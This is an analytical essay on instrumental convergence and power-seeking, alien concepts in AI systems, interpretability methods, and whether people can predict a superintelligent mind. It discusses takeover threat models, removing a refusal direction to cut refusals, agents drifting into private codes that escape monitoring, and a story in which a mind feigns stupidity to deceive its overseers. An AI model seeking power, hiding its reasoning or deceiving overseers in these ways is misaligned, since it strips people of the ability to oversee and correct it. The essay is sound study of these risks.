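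Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that wanting some power is very different from wanting enough to disempower humanity. He would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A machine that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad says anyone arguing that machines would seize control of the world has to show that they would care very little about the harm, and neither the theorems nor the informal arguments show this.

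This is a strong objection to treating catastrophe as a consequence of rationality alone. Thorstad's evidence that machines will care enough is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer shows that it could recognise the plan as wrong, but a person can recognise that a plan is wrong and still carry it out.

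### Goals that are easily satisfied

Omohundro's robot wants to win as many games as possible, so it can always use more resources. In her essay for AI Impacts, Grace describes a player who mainly wants to win the timed game in front of them, and so shouldn't spend the time raising money for chess lessons. Gallow makes a similar point about a machine whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to improve its own intelligence, the milk would arrive later.

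Grace adds that taking over the universe would help a little with almost any goal, including her search for romance, but it would take so many resources and so much effort that it makes no sense as a step toward most goals. It would presumably be easier for a superintelligence, but the resources and effort required would have to fall from absurd to trivial. She thinks evidence is needed to determine how much easier it would be.

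Bostrom had already considered a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there were 32 and that they met the specifications. Suppose it starts 99 per cent sure, and each check removes nine tenths of its remaining doubt. The first check makes it 0.9 percentage points surer, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. The gains never reach zero, so if checking has no downside for the machine, it will never have a reason to stop.

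But the machine would stop after two checks if it counted the resources used for each one as a loss equal to just 0.05 percentage points. Bostrom states this condition himself, and thinks advanced technology could make the resources needed very small. One self-copying spacecraft could eventually settle a large part of the universe using little more than the resources needed to launch it. Even a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet might then collect distant matter to build better defences. The danger therefore depends on designers failing to give the machine any reason to hold back. This is quite possible, but it is a weaker conclusion than the argument's supporters often claim.

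Another way to end scarcity is to want less. A machine that was short of copper could change its goal to one that didn't need copper. Supporters of instrumental convergence expect it to refuse, because the change would be a loss by the standard of its present goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a machine that gave up wanting copper wouldn't be making a mistake. It might still keep its goal, and people would need to know more about how it worked to predict what it would do.

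It is also somewhat unclear what it means for a resource to help. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For instance, buying a second computer helps a machine calculate the digits of pi compared with doing nothing, but it may not help compared with continuing to calculate.

### Minds that do not want to persist or multiply

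Animals compete for food and territory partly because they descend from animals that survived and bred. Engineers could build a machine without those urges, and Shanahan's dividing and merging minds would have little interest in their own survival. The convergence argument does not require such urges, since a machine without them might still need to keep running until it had finished a task.

A more serious problem with relying on such minds to be content is that their neighbours may not be. Even if only one machine in a million made copies of itself, its copies could soon outnumber all the rest. One kilogram of machinery that doubled its mass every year would outweigh the Earth in 83 years, if it could find the material. The doubling could not continue for ever, because the machines could not spread to new material faster than light. They would eventually run short, and so would the contented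 machines, even if those needed very little.

This argument describes what could happen if nobody stops the copying. It doesn't assume that a typical mind wants to multiply or that any of these machines has a concept of scarcity.

### Scarcity for a mind and scarcity for its neighbours

Limits on energy and signals apply to a machine whatever it thinks about, so the physical side of scarcity doesn't depend on human concepts in any way that supports the inconceivability argument.

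The motivational half does depend on whether a human concept fits the machine. Nothing can be scarce for a machine unless it wants or needs something, so anyone who doubts that it has goals should also doubt that it faces scarcity. Even if it has goals, they may be modest, short-term or easy to satisfy. The claim that nearly any intelligence would try to take over everything within reach is about what minds want, and it is much less secure than the claim that every mind has limits.

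However, resources can become scarce for people even if the machine wants nothing. When algae bloom in a lake and die, the bacteria that decompose them can use up the oxygen, and the fish suffocate. Similarly, a machine could use so much electricity or water that people run short. In both cases, people could measure how much was used without knowing whether the bacteria or the machine had goals.

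## What AI systems show about non-human concepts

Researchers can examine today's AI systems more closely than anyone can examine a brain, because they can record every number a model calculates, change one of them and run the model again. Nobody can study a superintelligence yet, but if machines tend to develop concepts that no human has, there may already be signs of it in these systems.

### How researchers look for a concept

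A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, changes these lists in a series of steps called layers, and uses the result to choose the next word. The intermediate lists are called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to activity in a human brain, because they encode the model's thoughts but are hard to read.

Suppose a small model has activations of three numbers. Researchers show it sentences about Paris and about other things, and notice that the Paris sentences make the second number high and the third low. They can then score any activation by subtracting the third number from the second. An activation of (2, 5, 1) scores 4, which suggests Paris, and (2, 1, 3) scores −2, which doesn't. This scoring rule is a simple version of the probes that Arghal and colleagues used to read a model's map of a maze. Researchers call the pattern it detects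 a direction, because three numbers can mark a point in space and the score rises as the point moves one particular way. Real models have thousands of numbers in each activation, but the arithmetic is the same.

A probe can detect something that the model never uses, just as engine noise can reveal a car's speed without moving the car. Researchers therefore also change a model's activations to see whether its behavior changes. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests. Removing it made the model refuse far less often, and adding it made the model refuse more.

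*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists three conditions that a pattern inside a model must meet to represent something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, and the model must use that information. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent. For example, someone who copied the model's pattern for Paris into its processing of a sentence about Rome could make the model treat Rome as Paris.

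Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't start from a concept the researcher already has. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation by adding a few of them together. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and try to name it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that even this method assumes that each concept is a direction and that only a few are active at once. But some models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which a single direction can't capture.

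### Xeno-representations

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether language models use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. *M* is the set of all distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* is the part of *M* that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are whatever is left:

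$$X = M\setminus H$$

If a model used only three distinctions (English or French, polite or rude, and one that nobody could make sense of), *X* would contain only the third. The definition doesn't settle whether *X* contains anything in a real model.

Which concepts belong in *X* depends on what "adequate" means. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, and English does not, but an English speaker can see the difference and learn the words in a minute. A concept that nobody has thought of yet could also start in *X* and move to *H* once somebody learned it. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and say they don't want to declare unfamiliar representations permanently unknowable. Cognitive closure would require a concept that stayed in *X* however well anyone explained it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concepts" for such concepts.

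Pierucci and colleagues also distinguish locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might find a pattern that appears when a model processes certain proofs, pieces of music and conversations. Strengthening the pattern might reliably change the words the model produces, and suppressing it might remove the effect. The researchers would then know where the pattern was and what it did, but not what it represented. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

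All the examples of xeno-representations in the paper are hypothetical, and some seem easy to understand. One makes distant words in a text more likely to share a letter, which would be a strange thing for a model to represent, but anyone can understand it. Another responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that doesn't resolve as expected, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. "Broken expectation" roughly covers these, though the model might be representing something more exact. If so, people could try to learn the concept from the examples, as children learn what a dog is from meeting dogs.

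Pierucci and colleagues also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A model might represent each as a list of numbers, but any two such lists can be averaged, so the existence of a halfway point doesn't show that it means anything. As they say, the halfway point would matter only if the model did something consistent with it.

### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that there are more possible distinctions inside a model than anyone could describe.

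1. A property of a model's internal state can be treated as a set of states, namely all those that have the property.
2. If there are infinitely many possible states, nobody can put all the sets of states in a numbered list.
3. Every description in words, mathematics or code is a finite string of symbols, and someone could put all such strings in a numbered list, starting with the shortest.
4. So some sets of states have no description.

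The second step comes from Georg Cantor. Suppose someone claims to have a numbered list of every set of whole numbers. We can build a new set that includes 1 exactly when the first set leaves it out, includes 2 exactly when the second set leaves it out, and so on. The new set differs from every set on the list, so the list is incomplete.

Real computers have finitely many states, so Pierucci and colleagues give a second version for them. A system with *N* states has 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible properties. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 states, and so about 1.8 × 10<sup>308</sup> properties. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10<sup>143</sup> descriptions of up to 100 characters, so fewer than one property in 10<sup>165</sup> could have a description that short. Someone could still describe any other property by listing the states that have it, but for a large model the list would usually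 be far too long to write down.

The mathematics is right, but it doesn't show which properties a model uses. It applies equally to ten light switches, which use no concepts. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these sets are arbitrary and that only experiments can show which ones a trained model represents.

There is also reason to think that a real model never uses a property with no finite description. A trained model is a finite computer file. If it treats some states differently from others, the file and the instructions for running it fully describe how. That description may run to hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody could understand it. So xeno-representations, if they exist, would be hard to understand because their descriptions were too long or too unfamiliar to follow. The infinite version of the argument doesn't address this difficulty, and the finite version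 shows only that properties in general often have long descriptions.

### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, by contrast, that AI systems built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to how they behave. They develop this into a principle of explanatory optimism. The strong version is that humans can understand *everything* important for the behaviour of an intelligence of a certain class, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The weak version is that they can understand *most* of it.

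The strong version resembles Deutsch's claim that people can explain anything explicable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for the strong version, and they leave it to others to define the class of intelligences it covers. They argue that research into how models work would get nowhere if the weak version were false. They may be right, but that doesn't show that the weak version is true.

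The weak version would be less reassuring than it sounds. If a model used a single alien concept on one request in a million, researchers could explain nearly everything it did and still not know why it behaved as it did on that request.

### Whether researchers find only what they can name

Neural networks could organise information in a vast number of ways, yet researchers who look inside them keep finding familiar concepts such as sentiment, location and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Enrico Fermi's question of why, in such a large universe, nobody has seen any aliens. They argue that researchers have mostly used methods that can find only familiar concepts. Probes need examples that somebody has already labelled, and researchers tend to judge even sparse autoencoders by whether they can name the features.

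This complaint is fair, so the familiar findings are weak evidence against xeno-representations, though the complaint provides no evidence for them. A better test would measure how much of a model's activity human descriptions leave out, and two methods from 2026 partly do this.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to translate activations into English and back. As *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, the first model receives an activation *z* and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and produces a reconstruction, *ẑ*. Researchers can then calculate the fraction of variance explained:

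$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\sum\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert z-\bar z\rVert^2}$$

Here *z̄* is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

One version scored about 0.8, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), but this may not show that English can express most of what is in an activation, because much of the score may have come from repeating the text the model had been reading. This version's descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from that text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. When researchers gave a second model only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description, it scored 0.64. The description recovered less than half of what those 12 tokens had left unexplained. The researchers don't consider this a major problem at present,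 because the version did well on their other tests.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a related worry. Rebuilding an activation doesn't require the text in the middle to make sense to people, so the two models could develop a private code in which "the harbour was calm" meant something about algebra. Developers discourage this by starting the models with readable descriptions and penalising them for drifting from ordinary English.

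The descriptions are still useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents given them did better than agents without them at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. But a score of 0.8 doesn't show what the missing fifth is. It could be noise, detail that doesn't fit in a short description, or something that English has no words for.

The other method is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates how a tiny change in an activation would affect what the model says, now or later in the text:

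$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

In this formula, *h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>* is the activation at layer *ℓ* and position *t* in the text, and *h*<sub>final,*t′*</sub> is the activation in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The 𝔼 is an average over positions in a thousand texts. Researchers can use the result to turn any activation into a list of words that it generally makes the model more likely to output.

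Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of AI models, illustrates this by asking a model called Qwen how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing anything else first, and the lens is a way to look for the unwritten step, "spider".

Gurnee and colleagues call the activity that the lens captures J-space. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and made sense of text, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. *J-Space*, a commentary on the work, describes an experiment in which a model could no longer report that a text was in Spanish or reason flexibly about that fact, but still used it automatically. The reasoning that people most want to follow therefore seems to depend on representations linked to words, which is some evidence against the idea that models do their serious thinking in alien concepts.

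However, the lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token. Most of the model's features lie outside J-space, and the lens's results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The features outside J-space needn't be alien, since models also represent things like parts of speech and the number of characters in a line, which their output may never mention.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

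### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far better than any human at chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, so it is a better test than a language model of which concepts a machine develops by itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless found many human chess concepts in the program's activations. This fits Minsky's view that problem-solvers facing the same problem arrive at similar ideas, at least in a game with fixed rules.

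Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found less agreement with human concepts in another program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent, which they describe as a drift toward "alien representations". A more mundane explanation is that the program may stop keeping a concept in a readable form once it has used it to narrow down its moves.

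Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero had and humans lacked. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the one it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction *v*, using as few numbers as possible, that scored the preferred continuation at least as high at every step *t*:

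$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here *z*<sup>+</sup> is an activation from the preferred continuation and *z*<sup>−</sup> is one from a worse continuation. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something.

They then discarded most of the directions they found. The first test was whether a direction could be taught to a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the relevant positions. After studying some examples, this student had to do better on new ones. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A second test removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because they weren't more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. About 17 out of 1,000 candidates would have passed both tests.

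Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what those concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
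| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to tempt Black into advancing a pawn, then moved it to the same square. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop (nine points for six by the usual count) and still stand better. This would have lost without the pawn's advance, which weakened Black's king just enough for the sacrifice to work.

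Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The sample was small, and the four grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odd moves. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, which would have helped rule this out.

The study is also poorly suited to finding concepts that no human could learn, because the researchers kept only those that a student could learn. Many of the discarded directions probably stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so they weren't necessarily alien.

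The researchers couldn't say exactly what some of AlphaZero's concepts were. For one concept, they say it isn't clear what the puzzles have in common for AlphaZero. Yet the grandmaster who studied that concept went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four. If that wasn't luck, people can begin to learn a machine's concept before anyone can put it into words.

### Whether different models arrive at the same concepts

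In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as AI models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even when some learn from text and others from pictures. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it were true, a model's concepts would depend more on the world than on the peculiarities of the model, which might make very alien concepts less likely.

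Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a flaw in the evidence. The usual measures of similarity tend to give larger networks higher scores, even when they have nothing more in common. To correct for this, they measured how similar the networks looked by chance when the data was shuffled, so that one network's activation for a dog might be paired with another's for a bridge.

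After the correction, the models still agreed about which concepts are close neighbours, but most of their apparent agreement about the overall arrangement of concepts disappeared. For example, two models might both place "dog" next to "wolf" and "fox" but disagree about how far all three are from "parliament".

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction may have removed the overall agreement because it was applied to the highest score across many layers. They regard the question as open. Even full convergence wouldn't show that humans share the models' concepts because, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, two models could converge on a distinction that makes no sense to people.

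### Proofs that AI systems found

Mathematics offers a different kind of test. If AI systems reason with concepts that people can't grasp, their best proofs might be correct but unintelligible. Pierucci and colleagues compare this possibility to Arkady and Boris Strugatsky's novel *Roadside Picnic*, in which alien visitors leave objects behind and people learn to use some of them without understanding how they work.

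One of the good test cases from the autumn of 2026 was 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that the number of steps must grow roughly as the square of the list's length. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, this would save about one step in a hundred if nothing else changed, so the result matters more for theory than for practice. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

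Later in October, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

Simplifying a proof, or making it prove more, is better evidence of understanding than successfully checking it. A computer can check every step of a proof that nobody understands, but to simplify or extend a proof, someone usually has to see which ideas it depends on.

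But these proofs were likely to be intelligible, because they came from models trained on human mathematics and used human definitions. People may also understand a proof without understanding how the model found it. About ten thousand agents exchanged millions of messages in the search that led to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which solved a famous problem about how fluids flow. Mathematicians can study the proof, but nobody could read all those messages.

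### Human text and strange abilities

Language models learn mainly from human writing, which is probably the best reason to expect familiar concepts in them. A model can better predict what a jealous character will say next if it represents jealousy. Pierucci and colleagues describe the Persona Selection Model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, in which a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, people could describe the assistant's beliefs and goals in roughly the terms they use for one another.

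Marks, Lindsey and Olah also discuss an opposing view, named after the Shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On this view, the underlying model is an agent that only plays the assistant, and its own goals might be "alien or inscrutable". Experiments on models' stated preferences, such as those of Mazeika and colleagues, can't easily show which view is right, because the assistant would answer the questions either way.

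In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI systems combine abilities in ways that would be very odd in a person. A system may outperform experts at one task and fail at another that almost anyone can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as people do and inwardly familiar if it works as people's minds do, so a chatbot can be outwardly familiar without being inwardly familiar.

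Researchers can make an image-recognition program mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle by changing the picture so slightly that nobody can see the difference. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that programs make such errors because they respond consistently to real patterns, although many critics had taken the errors as evidence that the programs understand nothing. The researchers imperceptibly altered pictures to make a program misclassify them, then labelled each picture with the program's wrong answer. A new program trained only on these pictures, whose labels looked wrong to people, learned to recognise many ordinary pictures correctly.

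This is probably the clearest known case of AI systems using distinctions that people don't make. It still falls short of an alien concept because, although people can't see the patterns, they can detect and measure them and explain how they affect a program.

A system that is strange in this way may still have goals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals, and apply this definition even to the strangest systems they discuss.

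Human text may also matter less in future. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments in which several AI agents learned to cooperate and were rewarded only for succeeding at a task. Kottur and colleagues found that such agents could invent codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela found that agents already able to communicate in human language drifted away from ordinary usage when their reward depended only on the task. Such training might also favour new concepts, because it doesn't reward agents for being understood by people.

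However, a strange code can express ordinary thoughts. If one agent goes to the red square whenever the other sends "7Q", an observer can work out what "7Q" means.

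## Predicting a mind one cannot follow

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses an example to show that people can foresee the end of a process without foreseeing any of its steps. A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. The visitor has no idea which way the friend will go at each junction, but is confident that they will reach the airport.

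Nobody can say exactly when a thermostat set to 20 degrees will switch the heating on next week, because that depends on the weather and on whether someone leaves the door open, but people can predict that the room will stay at about 20 degrees. If they can also predict outcomes this way for a mind far more capable than ours, they could know what it was going to bring about even though they couldn't follow its thinking.

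### Vinge's principle

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, never wrote his story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* recounts that he once tried to write a similar story, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can easily call a character a genius, but then has to think of the genius's ideas.

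According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in a domain too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves, for example, could make the same moves and play equally well. Predicting a stronger player might even be harder than matching one. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) points out that predicting every move of Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, would also require predicting his mistakes.

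Some individual chess moves are easy to guess. YoshaChess' *Oracle* reports that, 39 per cent of the time, amateurs chose the move that Stockfish, a leading chess program, ranked best. If they had the same independent chance on every turn, they would match Stockfish ten times in a row about once in 12,000 attempts.

A commenter on Arbital's page objected that someone could predict Deep Blue perfectly by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is possible in principle but would take far too long, as it would with a language model. Vinge's principle is therefore about what people can predict by their own reasoning in the time they have.

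### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, as White does at the start of a game. An observer who has no idea which it will choose gives each a probability of 5 per cent. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using the probabilities the observer would give for Deep Blue in the same position. The observer's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both machines. But the observer should expect to lose a game against Deep Blue and win one against RandomBlue.

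The 5 per cent has a different source in each case. RandomBlue chooses its move at random, as if rolling a 20-sided die. Deep Blue plays the move it calculates to be strongest, but the observer doesn't know which move that is. An observer who knew more about chess would give better odds, and RandomBlue would play better by using them. It would still be weaker than the observer, who would always play the best move they could see, while RandomBlue would only sometimes play it.

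When every move has the same odds, none is more surprising than another. But suppose that later in the game the machine could sacrifice its queen. The observer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the sacrifice would win, and that otherwise it would be a blunder. They also think Deep Blue would make the sacrifice nine times in ten if it were winning, but only once in 10,000 if it were a blunder. This gives the move a probability of about 0.9 per cent, so RandomBlue will make it with that probability too.

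If Deep Blue gives up its queen, the probability that the sacrifice is winning becomes

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.9}{0.01\times 0.9+0.99\times 0.0001}\approx 0.99$$

If RandomBlue makes the same move, the probability stays at 1 per cent, because RandomBlue was equally likely to make it whether it was brilliant or terrible. The surprising move should worry the observer if Deep Blue made it and encourage them if RandomBlue did. Deep Blue's choice is also evidence about the moves it rejected. If the observer had expected it to take a knight, they should now suspect that taking the knight was worse than it looked.

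Strictly speaking, the observer's beliefs about the two machines don't fit together. The rules of chess settle who has won once all the moves are known. If *W* is the set of games that the machine wins, and *m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the moves of both players in one of those games, the machine's chance of winning is

$$P(\text{win})=\sum_{W}\;\prod_{k}P(m_k\mid m_1,\dots,m_{k-1})$$

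If the observer gives both machines the same odds in every position, and would reply to both in the same way, the formula gives both the same chance of winning. The observer can expect different results only because nobody can do the full calculation. With 20 choices on each of 40 turns, one player's moves alone could go in about 10<sup>52</sup> ways. An observer with unlimited reasoning power could do the calculation. They would also work out which moves were strong and expect Deep Blue to make them, so they would never give both machines the same odds.

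Unlimited reasoning wouldn't make up for missing facts, though. Suppose a safe opens with a code of three numbers, each from 1 to 20. An observer who doesn't know the code can predict the owner's numbers no better than a burglar's guesses, but knows that the owner will open the safe and that the burglar has one chance in 8,000. A chess player can see everything that matters on the board, but a machine acting in the wider world may know things its observers don't. Even a perfect reasoner could then be sure that the machine would succeed without knowing what it would do.

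### What the forecast needs

To predict that a friend will get them to the airport, a visitor has to know that the friend wants to take them there, can plan a route and knows the city. The visitor must also be able to tell an airport from a bus station. More generally, people can make this kind of forecast only if they know the aim, have evidence of competence and can recognise results in that domain.

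Evidence of competence can come entirely from past results. A weak player would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster. So, as *Belief in Intelligence* points out, the belief that Kasparov is better has to be a belief about who will win. Chess ratings, which federations calculate from results alone, put a number on it. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average,

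$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 gives about 0.76. Nobody has to understand a single move to make this prediction.

If people have no evidence that a system is competent, they can predict only what it will try to do. A driver who moved to the city yesterday will probably try to find the airport but might end up somewhere else.

A system's good record can also be misleading. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but can't make use of them. A human can see that the game will be a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until it searches far enough ahead to reach the draw allowed after 50 moves without progress. Competence may vary much more between different kinds of task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that even the cleverest chess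 program couldn't find its way to city hall, and warn that excellent results on one type of task don't justify expecting competence at others.

Observers can just as easily underestimate such a mind. In the short story *That Alien Message*, humanity concludes that it lives in a simulation run by aliens who are not very intelligent and are trying to teach it the word for "rock". Humans think much faster than the aliens but pretend to be stupid, so the aliens have no evidence of what humans can do and suspect nothing. It is too late for the aliens three of their days after they start talking to humanity.

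People may correctly forecast a result they can't recognise, but get little use from the forecast. Someone who doesn't know the rules of Go can confidently predict that a master will beat a beginner, but can't tell from the final board whether this has happened, so they can predict only what the referee will announce. Someone who has never seen an air conditioner can at least feel the room getting cooler. If a machine aimed to make the world better by a standard people didn't understand, they might have no one to tell them whether it had succeeded and no way to recognise success themselves.

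If the visitor doesn't know where the driver wants to go, they can't predict where the car will end up. They can still expect the driver to stay on the road, avoid lorries and stop for petrol, since these help with almost any journey.

### A machine of unknown purpose

*Recognizing Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a visitor to another planet who finds a large machine of gleaming metal. Its gears mesh perfectly at high speed, and its cables carry heavy currents without resistance even when warm. The visitor could understand much of the machine without knowing its purpose. The cables carry power from one place to another. The gears transmit force, which is useful if it is more efficient to generate force in one place and distribute it. The metal keeps its shape, so the machine can keep doing whatever it does.

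From this, the visitor could predict that cutting a cable would stop whatever it supplied. They might also guess that the builders, if still around, would repair the cable. But they couldn't tell whether the machine was a hospital or a weapon, since both need good wiring.

Some readers objected that nobody can judge a design without knowing its purpose. A set of gears that flies apart is badly made for a clock but may be exactly right for a bomb. The objection is partly correct, because the visitor does have to assume that the cable is meant to carry current. But they can test this assumption by measuring the current, without any theory of what the whole machine is for.

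The visitor has less reason to conclude that the builders were intelligent. The young of one kind of planthopper, a jumping insect, have tiny gears that make their back legs push off together, and those gears evolved without a designer. A reader commenting on *[SEQ RERUN] Recognizing Intelligence* suggested that alien "bees" might assemble metal gears by instinct, in which case all their machines would probably be very similar. Machines that solved the same problem in different ways would therefore be better evidence of thought.

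The inference also assumes that the builders' aims are fairly stable. *Recognizing Intelligence* considers an agent whose goals change completely at random from moment to moment. Such an agent would have no use for durable metal, and anything it built would look no more like a machine than a heap of dust does. Nobody could detect its intelligence, but it could achieve hardly anything.

In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram thinks people overlook a great deal of intelligence for a less extreme reason. In his view, alien intelligence is all around us, in systems whose computations are as sophisticated as ours but don't correspond to anything we care about. This is a very broad use of the word "intelligence", but if he is right, people who look for pipes and cables will find only minds with problems like ours.

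### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned Vinge's principle into a short proof by contradiction.

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
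5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The third step works only if the person works out the predictions themselves. A student who copies a classmate's answers will match every answer without being as clever as the classmate. Similarly, if a superintelligence announced its plans every morning and always kept to them, people could predict its actions by listening.

Even with that condition, the proof shows only that people would fail to predict at least one decision. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, and says that this doesn't rule out statistical predictions that are better than chance. Someone could predict nine decisions in ten, or be certain of the outcome, without contradicting the proof. People can also be sure that every action will have some property without knowing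 which action it will be. For example, the audience knew that Deep Blue wouldn't move a rook diagonally, even though they couldn't predict its next move.

Yampolskiy surveys what other writers have thought predictable about a superintelligence. Bostrom expected one to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a large fraction of the speed of light. That forecast assumes the superintelligence would want to expand. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting with what the laws of physics rule out, which is safer because it assumes nothing about motives.

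Some evidence comes from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of them, nobody knows a faster way to predict the grid exactly than to run it. Israeli and Goldenfeld built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of such grids without the small details. This shows that the broad behaviour of a process can be predictable even when its details are not, but it does not show that the same is true of a superintelligence.

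### When a mind shares little with ours

When people predict one another by imitating each other's thoughts, they rely on having both the same thoughts and similar connections between them. A person who hears that a neighbour is going to the shop can guess what the neighbour will do if it is shut, because the thought of going to the shop is connected to other thoughts in similar ways in both their minds.

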